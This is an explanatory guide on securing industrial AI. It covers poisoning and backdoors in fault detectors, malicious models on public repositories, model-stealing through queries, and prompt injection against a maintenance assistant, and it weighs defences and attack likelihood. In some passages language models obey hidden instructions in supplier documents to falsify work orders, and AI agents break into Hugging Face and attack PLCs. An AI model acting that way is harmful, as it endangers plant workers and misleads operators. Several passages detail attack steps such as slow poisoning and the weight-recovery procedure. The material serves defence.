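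Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a trigger in a fault detector for a simulated power grid. The detector was 84% accurate on data without the trigger, compared with 87% for an untouched detector. The study is weaker evidence of a practical threat because the attacker helped to train the model and altered at least 10% of the training data, which would be more than five weeks of readings for a plant with a year of data.

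Attackers can also tamper with a model through an outside training service. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker runs the service and poisons both the data and the training procedure of a forecasting model. The backdoor is in the learned weights and leaves the model's structure unchanged, so the customer can't find it by inspecting the structure. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by falsifying a few sensor readings.

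### Plants that retrain on their own recent data

Machines wear and products change, so a detector trained on past normal operation goes out of date. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes a water-treatment testbed that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. Regular retraining solves this problem, but it also lets anyone who can falsify new readings influence what the detector later accepts as normal, even without access to the training computer.

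Suppose System B, the press anomaly detector, learns the average pressure of 200 bar and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5 bar away from it. It retrains every week on the previous week's readings. An attacker reports 204 bar for the first week and adds 4 bar each week after that. After five weeks, the detector's average is 220 bar, and no alarm has sounded. If the detector retrained on the last ten weeks instead, an attacker who always stayed 4 bar above the current average would move that average by only 2.4 bar in five weeks. However, the detector would adapt just as slowly to real changes in pressure.

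*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested ten poisoning attacks on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal readings, using data from SWaT, the scaled-down water-treatment plant. The detector resisted all ten. Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues succeeded in poisoning a similar detector on the same data. Their attacker controlled one water-level sensor, and its false readings reached both the controller and the detector. The detector retrained only on data that had not set off an alarm, so each false reading had to avoid an alarm when it arrived. The simpler of their two methods moved the readings part of the way towards the planned attack, took a smaller step if that caused an alarm, and repeated this after each retraining.

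The detector's settings strongly affected the results, which may explain the contrast. With the simpler method, a detector that examined two time steps at once accepted all seven planned attacks after 1 to 11 batches of false readings. One that examined 30 steps accepted six of them after 5 to 39 batches, but never the seventh. The longer view lowered the normal detection score only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.83. Using a short-view and a long-view detector together worked even better. On artificial data, an attack that needed 8 batches against one detector and 5 against the other needed 62 when both were used.

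Kravchik and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and never tried the method on a running plant. They also note that real changes in the process can undo slow poisoning before it is complete.

### An alarm level set on contaminated data

Contamination can raise a detector's alarm threshold even if the model learns nothing from it. Some detectors, including the water-distribution detector in the previous section, set this threshold at the 99.5th percentile of their errors on the training data. Suppose there are 100,000 training windows (short stretches of readings), and the 1,000 with the largest errors come from an attack. The 99.5th percentile then has 500 attack windows above it and 500 below. If the attacker repeats the attack, about half of it will go undetected.

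More generally, if attack windows with the largest errors make up a share *c* of the training data, and *c* is above 0.5%, then

share of the attack that passes = 1 − 0.005 / *c*

If 2% of the training data is contaminated, three quarters of the attack goes undetected, and at 5%, nine tenths does. Below 0.5%, the alarm threshold stays within the range of normal windows, so the attacker gains little. A long attack may still trigger an alarm during its more severe half, but an attacker who knows the threshold can use only the milder half.

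The remedy is to set the alarm level on separate data that the factory knows to be clean.

### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

In an August 2026 study, Ozbek and colleagues measured how much contaminated training data still harms detectors when their alarm levels are set on clean data. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT data that were supposed to contain only normal operation. They contaminated the data by inserting random attack readings, inserting the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or adding random noise to normal readings. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data. They measured the harm using F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

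| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs sequences of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
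| Nearest neighbours | Measures distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstructs it from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Checks how rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Measures distance to groups of normal readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
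| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Measures distance from a central normal state | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data also had the five largest drops in score. Random attack readings did the most harm. When they made up 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. In the main training pool, 1% is only about 46 minutes of readings.

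The stable detectors missed more attacks even with clean training data. The isolation forest missed 42% of attack readings and PCA 31%, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the one-class SVM the best compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for the nearest-neighbour detector, so a factory could run it as a second check.

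I would treat the steepest falls with some caution because, for most of the detectors, the study split readings between training and testing at random. A planted attack reading could therefore come from one second before a test reading in the same attack, and a detector that looks for near neighbours will accept the second reading if it has learned the first. Someone who planted data from a different attack might achieve less. On the other hand, nobody chose the planted data to do the most harm. The noise barely affected any detector, but it was random, whereas an attacker would choose the changes. PCA's good result has a similar limit, because researchers showed in 2009 that carefully designed poison can distort PCA-based detectors.

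### Provenance records, filters and reference sets

A factory should also keep a provenance record for its own training data, including who labelled or changed each example and when. IIoT World's *AI in Manufacturing Introduces a New Risk*, an article sponsored by the data company Cybus, also recommends asking who controls retraining. If the factory discovers in June that someone stole a labeller's login in March, it can use the record to remove the photographs labelled with that login and retrain. Without the record, it might have to discard a whole year's labels. But the record can't show whether a sensor reading was true, so data from a tampered sensor can have nothing wrong in its record.

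Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested a filter that estimates what a backdoor trigger looks like and removes the images that contain it. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 4.9% of the time.

Filtering is much less useful when poisoned data look normal. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes triggers hidden in correctly labelled pictures, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistakes. Engineers face a similar problem with the data they use to design controllers. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026), researchers altered such data so that the resulting controller made the process unstable, without changing the data's anomaly score. The attacker in this study knew exactly how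 the real process behaved, which few outsiders do.

A trusted reference set is a collection of verified examples that the factory keeps separate from its everyday data. Each new model must perform well on it before the factory uses it. If the same login can change both the historian and the reference set, an attacker who obtains that login can poison both. System B's set should include recordings of real faults, such as a leaking seal, because a poisoned detector may make no errors on normal data.

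The choice of examples also matters. Suppose a poisoned version of System A misses every crack near a bolt hole, and these make up 3% of all cracks. A set of 50 randomly chosen cracked discs has a 22% chance of containing no such cracks (0.97⁵⁰), and a set of 100 has a 5% chance. Deliberately including every known type of crack is cheaper than collecting hundreds more discs at random. This doesn't help against the hidden dot, because no disc in the set has one.

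### When companies train a model together

Federated learning is meant to keep each participant's data private, so participants can't inspect each other's data, and the server can only compare the updates they send. Suppose three honest companies send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for some weight in the model, and an attacker sends 10. The average is 3.25, but the median is 1.05, so taking the median almost eliminates the attacker's influence. If two of the four participants are attackers and the values are 1.0, 1.1, 10 and 12, the median is 5.55, hardly better than the average of 6.03.

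In Mitra and colleagues' engine model, too, taking the median worked no better than having no defence when two of the four operators colluded. Only Krum, a method that uses the update closest to its neighbours and ignores the rest, withstood the attack. In the example, Krum would choose 1.0 or 1.1, but if both attackers sent exactly 10, it would choose 10. Combining Krum with a separate final part of the model for each operator cut the hidden trigger's success rate from 94.9% to 2.8% and slightly reduced accuracy. Mitra and colleagues expect that an attacker who altered only a few layers could probably get past this combined defence.

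### Malicious models on a public repository

A factory usually adapts a ready-made image or language model instead of building its own. The model's file may contain malicious code that attacks the computer that loads it, or weights with a backdoor. These need different defences, because a virus scanner can't recognise a backdoor and testing the model's answers can't find hidden code.

Some file formats are unsafe by design. Files in pickle, a common Python format, can run code as soon as a program loads them. Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, checks pickle files against lists of allowed and forbidden operations, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) warns that such lists are inherently incomplete.

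A case from November 2026 involved a different format, GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own computers. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. Despite the title, the number of victims is uncertain, because some people may have downloaded a model more than once or never run the malicious part.

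In the largest campaign, the attackers hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of two model files, in a section that the software running the models does not read. The models worked normally. Days later, the attackers changed the template that formats each conversation so that the models would generate requests for users to run a command that started the hidden program. A factory that tested such a model on the day it arrived and then accepted updates automatically would have received the malicious template after the test. It is safer to keep one tested version and test each update as if it were a new model.

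Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the count covers only malicious GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports another case that came to light in the same week, in which the security company JFrog found fake models whose accompanying code stole login details. If the user had allowed code supplied with models to run, it could do so before the computer had read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

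Training data can also be used to attack the computer that processes it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. They then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. A factory should therefore open outside datasets and models on a computer with no connection to the plant.

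### Safe formats, signatures and searches for backdoors

Safetensors is a format for storing a model's weights without executable code. Düzgün notes that its loader also rejects files with extra data at the end, which would have blocked the hidden Windows program. This check would not have blocked the altered template, because in this format the template is stored in a separate file.

A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The factory could set System A's edge device to accept only models that the factory has tested and signed. An attacker who could write to the model store but didn't have the signing key then couldn't install anything. The key should be on a separate computer, since an attacker who takes over the training computer could otherwise sign a poisoned model. A publisher's signature offers less protection, because a dishonest publisher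 can sign a malicious model too. The bill of materials described earlier also offers less protection if the supplier doesn't know that its own starting model was poisoned.

Neither measure reveals a backdoor in the weights. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) presents a search that needs only the finished model and some clean examples. For each pair of classes, it looks for a small pattern that makes the model mistake many examples of one class for the other. If one pair needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor, and the pattern is an estimate of the trigger. This method suits System A poorly because its only two classes, sound and defective, leave little to compare. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that searches for one fixed pattern also miss triggers that change with each picture.

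### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't steal a model's file may be able to collect its answers and train a copy on them. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) measures such copies by the number of queries they took, their accuracy and their fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original. A competitor who wants to inspect its own discs needs accuracy, while an attacker preparing an evasion attack needs fidelity, because the copy must be fooled by the same changes as the original. Accuracy and fidelity can differ, since two models that are each 99.5% accurate may disagree on up to 1% of discs.

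An attacker may need few queries to steal a very simple model, such as the simplified System B from the first section. It multiplies each of 40 readings by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. Suppose the attacker knows one set of readings that causes an alarm and one that doesn't, with totals 10 apart. The attacker tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half in which the alarm starts, and repeats. After seven tests, this gives a quiet set whose total is less than 0.1 below the alarm level. The attacker then raises each reading in that set by 1, one at a time, which causes an alarm only if that reading's weight is positive. After 47 tests in total, the attacker knows every weight and can work out which changes to the readings will silence the alarm.

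On the real press, this would cause about 20 alarms if half the weights are positive, and the staff would probably notice. On a stolen copy, the attacker can run as many tests as they like in private. An exact copy is also better than a substitute, because a deception that works on it will work on the original if both receive the same inputs. A deception developed on a substitute may fail, as some did on a second detector of the same design in the water-treatment experiments described earlier.

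Copying a realistic model takes far more queries, but an attacker may still be able to make enough of them. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied the function of models that detect gallbladder cancer and COVID-19. Their attacker had no access to the original training data and could make only a limited number of queries. To get more out of each query, the attacker also trained the copy on pictures it never sent to the original. These are medical models, but System A has a similar task, sorting pictures into a few classes.

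A query limit slows such copying and makes it easier to notice. If System A normally checks 10,000 discs a day and the limit is 12,000, an attacker with access to the model has 2,000 spare queries a day, or 60,000 a month. A limit doesn't stop someone from recording the photographs and results that cross the line's network, which provides 10,000 examples a day without any queries. Encrypting the connection between the camera, the edge device and the PLC helps more against this, if the equipment supports it. Giving outsiders only "sound" or "defective", without a score, makes each answer less informative, but an attacker could work out all the weights of the simplified System B from its alarms alone.

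### Taking a model from an edge device

When a model runs on an edge device, a thief may be able to take the model file itself. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists factory models for quality control and predictive maintenance among the targets, because they could reveal trade secrets and manufacturing processes. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) considers an attack in which a thief takes a shared model from one device and also learns about its defences. Any filter that works only while it is secret then fails on every device at once.

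Encrypted storage protects the model on a device stolen from a shelf or removed from a machine, provided the key is in a security chip and not in a file beside the model. It protects much less while the device is running, because the model has to be readable in memory, and an attacker who has logged in with full privileges may be able to copy it from there. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that edge devices' limited resources restrict the protection they can run.

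The company could train a slightly different model for each plant, so that deceptions developed on a stolen copy of one would be less likely to work on the others. But it would have to test and maintain five models instead of one, and many deceptions might still work across plants. For System A, removing the default password and limiting who can log in would probably achieve more for less money.

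### Recovering process secrets

Stolen models can also reveal how a factory works. CEN-CENELEC's definition of confidentiality attacks includes model inversion, which reconstructs information about the training data, and membership inference, which works out whether a particular example was in that data. Membership inference often relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. A competitor could use it to check whether a press maker had trained its model on a certain customer's data.

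A thief who has copied an anomaly detector may not need such a sophisticated method. If a copy of System B flags every pressure outside 195 to 205 bar, the thief can guess that the set point is about 200 bar. Repeating this for oil temperature and motor current gives a fair outline of the process.

Some detectors reveal much more because they store actual training data. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps past readings to compare with new ones, and the one in the study by Ozbek and colleagues trained on 50,000. Anyone who steals such a detector also gets those readings. A factory might consider PCA because it stores only averages and patterns of variation, which reveal less about any particular moment, and because it held up better against contaminated training data.

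Deliberately sharing data can leak the same secrets without an attack on the model. Before sending System B's readings to a supplier for retraining, the factory could subtract the set point, so that 190 bar becomes −10 and the supplier learns how the pressure varies but not its actual value. This works only if the model doesn't need the actual pressure. The factory can also remove order numbers and product names, keep the data for a limited time and require the supplier to delete its copy. It can't easily verify the deletion, so withholding data is the safest option.

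Federated learning avoids sending raw data, but the updates that participants share can still reveal something about that data. Adding random noise to each update makes the data harder to infer but usually reduces the model's accuracy. The noise can also make poisoned updates harder to detect, so a company joining such a scheme has to decide whether it is more worried about partners who want its secrets or about an attacker who has broken into a partner's systems.

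## Language-model assistants and agents connected to the plant

To fool System A with a doctored photograph, an attacker has to calculate changes to thousands of pixels. System C, the maintenance assistant, works with ordinary text, so an attacker may only need to write a sentence and get it into a document the assistant reads.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools, such as a program that searches repair records or one that writes a value to a controller. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to give it. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Many products connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

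### What factories use them for

Ultimo's *AI cuts unplanned downtime for food manufacturers* (2026) describes a deployment much like System C. In August 2026 the software company announced that Steenland Chocolate was using its maintenance agents. The agents draw on work orders, equipment records and shift logs to plan maintenance, flag recurring faults and show technicians how colleagues fixed similar faults. The software logs every action, and Ultimo says the maintenance team remains in control.

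GE Appliances (2026) announced in April that it had deployed more than 800 agents across manufacturing, logistics and its supply chain. Some summarise a shift's production data. Another handles messages with more than 600 suppliers, and the company credits it with a 25% cut in backorders. An attacker who hijacked a supplier's mailbox could send text to that agent. If each supplier had a 1% chance of a hijacked mailbox in a given year, GE Appliances could expect about six hijacked supplier mailboxes a year.

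Other agents write the programs that run machines. On 20 April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which programs PLCs, designs operator screens and configures devices (Siemens, 2026). Siemens tested it with over 100 companies in 19 countries and reports that it works two to five times faster than people do by hand. The agent checks its own output before an engineer reviews it. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a competing platform from Rockwell Automation that links agents across engineering, operations and maintenance.

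### How prompt injection works

When a technician asks System C why the press is losing pressure, the software combines the developer's instructions, the technician's question, extracts from manuals and the results of any earlier tool calls into one long text. The model processes this text as a single sequence and predicts what should come next. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give developers' instructions priority, but this training does not guarantee that the model will do so. An instruction in a supplier's document can therefore influence the output just as one from the technician would.

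Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing malicious instructions in text that the model reads. The attacker can type them into the assistant (direct injection) or put them in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model will read later (indirect injection). Indirect injection is the greater worry for a factory because the attacker needs no login there. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that injected text can also affect which tool an agent selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets the results of earlier tool calls.

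Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. That is much harder with a language model, which is designed to interpret free text. Maintenance manuals make it harder still, because they consist of instructions. System C should pass on "tighten the bolts to 80 newton metres" and ignore "tell the technician that no inspection is needed", though both are instructions in the same document.

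### From a supplier's document to the press

Suppose an attacker takes over an account at the firm that supplies the press's hydraulic seals and adds text to a service bulletin that readers can't see but the software extracts. Weeks later, a technician asks System C to draft a work order for a leaking seal, and the search function retrieves the bulletin. If the injection works, the draft gives the wrong pressure for a relief valve. Once the technician approves the draft, it becomes an official factory work order containing the false value.

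In the proposed version of System C, the same text could make the model call the tool that changes press settings. The command would reach the PLC through an approved connection with a valid login, so a firewall would be unlikely to block it. The command might still do no damage. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether attackers' own AI agents could turn PLC access into lasting physical effects, notes that control logic may overwrite a valid command or that the command may not matter to the process.

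Serious harm requires the combination of untrusted input, access to something valuable and the power to act. The table applies these conditions to different versions of System C.

| Version of System C | Text from outsiders | Something valuable | Power to act | Worst likely result of injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from manuals that the factory has checked | No | Repair history | No | None, unless someone tampers with the manuals |
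| Drafts work orders using supplier documents | Yes | Repair procedures | Through the technician who approves the draft | Unsafe repair |
| Can also send emails | Yes | Repair history and process settings | Yes | Theft of process secrets |
| Can change press settings | Yes | The press | Yes | Damage or injury |

The second row shows that a person can give an assistant the power to act. In a July 2025 experiment described in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), hidden text in an attached document made an assistant change a value in a simulated plant, after the user had approved all such changes in advance. veganmosfet counted only two necessary conditions, untrusted text and the ability to act. The difference is mostly in how the conditions are counted, because permission to control a pump provides both access to something valuable and the power to act on it.

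### How often injection succeeds

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the measurements closest to System C. The researchers gave five language models six kinds of industrial paperwork, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. They hid a malicious instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to override its task, leave out information, falsify information, break the required format or leak something confidential.

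Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was 73.2% when the instructions were at the end of the prompt and 57.0% when they were in the document, where a false supplier bulletin would put them.

Injection succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 55.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic. The study gives two different version names for the Claude model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models are about as old, so the study's overall success rate probably overstates the risk with the best current models.

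The Claude model resisted most attacks well, but falsification succeeded in 45% of attempts on it, compared with 5% or less for every other kind of attack. On GPT-4o, falsification succeeded every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks like normal editing, and suppliers do sometimes write that an earlier figure was wrong.

Work orders had the highest falsification rate of the six tasks, 97% across the five models. The study's averages imply that each model had the same number of trials, so even if every attempt on the other four succeeded, about 85% of those on the Claude model must have succeeded. Instructions to leave something out of a work order worked only 27% of the time, so an attacker would have had more success changing the relief valve's pressure than removing a safety step.

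These rates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers counted successes by searching the output for text that suggested an attack had worked. In one trial, the Claude model flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but repeated it in the warning, which was a real leak. The same search might also count a harmless warning as a success if it quotes a false price. The documents were also synthetic, and the models only wrote text and did not operate equipment.

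A low attack success rate may not protect a factory for long, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 68% chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same model are not fully independent, but an attacker can vary the wording. *Skill-Inject* (2026) notes that even mature products such as GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot remained vulnerable to carefully written injections.

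Running a model on site keeps plant data and code away from outside cloud services, but the small models that are easiest to run locally were also the easiest to attack in the study. Newer small models may do better. On 3 December, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code offline on an edge device. The announcement includes no results on prompt injection, so a buyer should ask for them.

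### Controller code written by AI

An agent that writes PLC programs gives attackers another way to reach a machine. A flaw in the program can cause harm years after the factory has disconnected the AI.

*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) examines how an attacker could plant a comment that leads a coding assistant to write a lasting weakness into the victim's software. A comment is a note in a program that the computer ignores but a language model reads. Because the victim's own assistant writes the harmful code, the attacker doesn't have to get it past a scanner.

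The study concerns general software, but agents that program controllers also read outside files. Siemens (2026) announced in June that its agent can now read electrical design files and generate tags from them, the names that link a PLC program to physical devices. If an attacker swapped two valves in such a file, the program might open the wrong one. The agent looks for inconsistencies, which should help with honest mistakes, but a carefully altered file may contain none.

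An attacker could also poison the model that writes the code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that hid insecure examples in the explanatory text of programs used as training data. In one experiment it covers, the largest models were the most susceptible, and common defences could not remove the bad behaviour.

AI-written code can be dangerous even when no one has attacked the system. Chigullapally and colleagues describe older models whose controller code failed to compile or lacked safety parts. Adding formal verification raised the success rate from about 50% to 72%. Current models write much better code, but verification is still useful because it can also expose sabotage.

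Formal verification checks mathematically whether a program can break a stated rule, such as "the ram never moves while something interrupts the light curtain". Suppose malicious code breaks this rule only when a product number has one particular value out of 65,536. A thousand tests with random product numbers have a 1.5% chance of including that value, whereas formal verification covers all 65,536 values. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) applies the method to malicious PLC logic that waits for a trigger.

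Verification finds only violations of written rules, so a program can obey every rule about the light curtain and still wear out a seal. Engineers should write the rules themselves, because otherwise an attacker who influences the agent could corrupt both the program and the test. For the same reason, the Siemens agent's check of its own work helps catch mistakes but is not an independent security check. An engineer should also compare the new program with the old one, try it on a simulated controller and personally load it onto the PLC.

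### Should language models act on equipment?

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that models can produce plausible falsehoods even when nobody attacks them. They urge caution about AI control in general, because problems can escalate before operators notice, but they do not ban it outright. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors or other points at which a person can intervene.

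Hans Beckhoff, founder of the German automation company Beckhoff, told *Motion and Mechatronics* that the company was moving AI "away from chat windows and directly into machines". It plans an extension that will help staff operate and troubleshoot running equipment, according to its *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering*. Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* argues that an MCP layer between the AI and the machine lets engineers keep interlocks and value checks in the PLC.

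In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) takes a position between the two. He treats autonomy as a gradual transfer of authority and requires different evidence for advice, supervisory influence and independent action. In his view, a system should gain authority only if it has proved dependable, operators can challenge its outputs and a fallback is available.

The evidence strongly supports the agencies on safety decisions. Even the most resistant model that Watson and colleagues tested usually wrote false information into work orders when an attacker told it to. Such a model should not decide whether it is safe to reach into a press. The case against using language models for any other control is weaker, because the study did not test agents whose commands were subject to a limit in a PLC or a person's approval.

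The manufacturers Siemens and GE Appliances report faster work and fewer backorders, but neither result measures resistance to attack. An MCP layer helps only if it checks what passes through it. In veganmosfet's experiment, the connecting software had no bug and carried out a permitted command. The layer also adds 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, according to Control Design, while the control loop has to run in under 10 milliseconds. Language models are therefore better suited to choosing set points than to controlling fast movements.

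Thermos's approach fits the evidence best, provided that each stage includes deliberate attacks. A year without incidents is little evidence of resistance to prompt injection if nobody tried it. In the brake-disc factory, System C could start by drafting work orders and later get read-only access to live press data. There is no good reason to let it change settings, since that would save only about 6 minutes a day compared with the stored list.

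A factory with more to gain could let the agent choose only from settings that engineers have already tested and stored in the PLC. An attacker could then spoil a batch by selecting the wrong setting for a disc, but could not create a dangerous setting.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, so the factory should limit what can happen when the model follows them. A filter that looks for such instructions can help, but attackers can reword their text until it gets through, so testers should try to get past the filter in the same way.

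**Narrow permissions.** CODESYS, which makes software for programming controllers, divides the tools it offers to AI into read-only and write tools. In the Rockwell demonstration, the agent starts with no access and receives only the access that an approved task requires. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so injected text can't change them. System C needs permission to read manuals and repair tickets and to create drafts, but not to approve work orders, send emails or open web pages.

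Permissions are harder to manage as the number of agents grows. GE Appliances lets employees create agents with little or no programming. If a security review took 30 minutes, reviewing 800 agents would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A more practical approach would be to give new agents read-only access to a few approved sources and review every request for more access.

**Separate identities.** An agent that uses a technician's login gets all of that technician's permissions, and no one can tell from the log which of them made a change. CISA and its partners recommend giving AI a distinct identity in logs. If System C has its own account, the factory can also disable System C without locking out the technician.

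**Separating planning from untrusted text.** One part of the system can plan the steps from the technician's request alone, before anything reads the supplier's document. A second model then reads the document but has no tools, and can return only a fixed set of items, such as a part number and a pressure. An instruction hidden in the document can't add a step to the plan, but it can still falsify the pressure. Ordinary software should compare that value with another trusted source, such as a manual that the factory checked when it installed the press. Watson and colleagues also recommend cross-checking several sources.

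This separation can severely reduce an agent's usefulness in complex tasks, according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers. Troubleshooting is an example, because each step depends on the result of the last. The loss should be smaller for routine work orders, which mostly follow a template.

A person's approval helps only if the person checks the details, and veganmosfet's scenario shows how easily people stop doing so. If System C drafts 40 work orders a day and each takes 3 minutes to check properly, checking them all takes two hours. If only five involve safety devices, pressures or electrical isolation, the factory could require the full check for those five and a quicker look at the rest. The five full checks would take 15 minutes. Ordinary software should sort the drafts and show the old value, the new value and the source document,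 because injected text can also distort the model's own summary.

Models sometimes give useful warnings. In one trial by Watson and colleagues, the Claude model reported that a supplier's quote contained an instruction to change the price to 1 cent, and used the correct price of $11,040. A factory should send such warnings to its security staff and call the supplier on a phone number it already has, since someone may have broken into the supplier's systems.

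## Estimating how likely and how damaging an attack is

The brake-disc factory's team now has a long list of possible attacks, from a tilted camera to a false service bulletin, and can't treat them all as equally urgent. To rank them, the team has to estimate how much damage each attack would do and how likely it is in a given year. The damage is usually easier to estimate because it depends mostly on the factory's own machines, products and contracts, while the likelihood depends on people the team knows nothing about.

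### How much damage an attack would do

| Kind of harm | What to estimate | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | People within reach and the worst plausible injury | Staff working close to the machine; safety devices that the attacker can also reach |
| Lost production | Days stopped, lost margin per day and cost of recovery | No fallback; spare parts that take months to arrive |
| Defective goods | Number of products to recall and cost of each | Slow detection; no record of which products are affected |
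| Environment | Clean-up, fines and lasting damage | Oil or chemicals near a drain |
| Theft | Value of the lost lead over competitors | A stolen model that other plants also use |

When the line stops, the factory loses the price of the discs it would have made, minus the materials and energy it saves by not making them. If that margin is €15 a disc and the line makes 10,000 discs a day, the factory loses €150,000 a day, or €1.2 million over an eight-day stoppage. Hiring specialists to rebuild the computers might add €300,000. The factory would lose less if staff could inspect discs by hand in the meantime or make up the lost output at weekends.

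Other companies can lose far more. A cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks from the start of September 2025, and the company reported £196 million in related costs for that quarter. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies major incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers. A brake-disc maker should therefore check whether its contracts make it liable if a missed delivery stops a customer's production line.

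Defective goods can cost more than a stoppage because the damage grows until someone notices. If an attacker makes System A less sensitive and nobody notices for 50 days, the factory ships up to 5,000 defective discs among 500,000. If it can't tell which discs are defective, it has to recall all 500,000. At an average of €18 a disc, that costs €9 million, and the investigation might add €1 million. If the factory has stored each disc's photograph with its serial number, it can run an untouched model on the photographs and recall perhaps 1% of the discs. This works only if the attacker changed the model but not the photographs.

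### How likely an attack is

The likelihood of an attack depends mainly on motive, access, skill and exposure, meaning how many potential attackers can find the system. Attackers have a strong motive to stop the line for ransom, and doing so takes little specialised skill. Making System A pass cracked discs brings in no obvious income, and the attacker has to understand the model or be able to replace it. The risk of prosecution may deter a competitor who wants to steal the model.

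It helps to separate the number of attempts from the chance that each one succeeds. If criminals make four serious attempts a year on System A's edge device, and each independently has a 5% chance of stopping the line, the chance of at least one stoppage is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Two attempts would make it about 10%, and ten about 40%. The team can then look for evidence on each part. For example, network logs give a rough idea of how often outsiders try to get in, though most of those attempts are not serious.

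The absence of past attacks on the factory is weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. An attack with a 26% chance of happening each year still has a 5% chance of not happening in ten years (0.74¹⁰).

### What the incident record can tell a factory

Attackers do reach industrial equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. According to *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026), the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies warned critical infrastructure organisations in August 2026 about hackers using AI to attack Siemens PLCs. A brake-disc factory may well use Siemens PLCs too.

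The factory couldn't use even a complete count of attacks on control equipment to estimate how often outsiders tamper with inspection cameras, because an attacker can flood a waterworks through its controllers without fooling an AI model.

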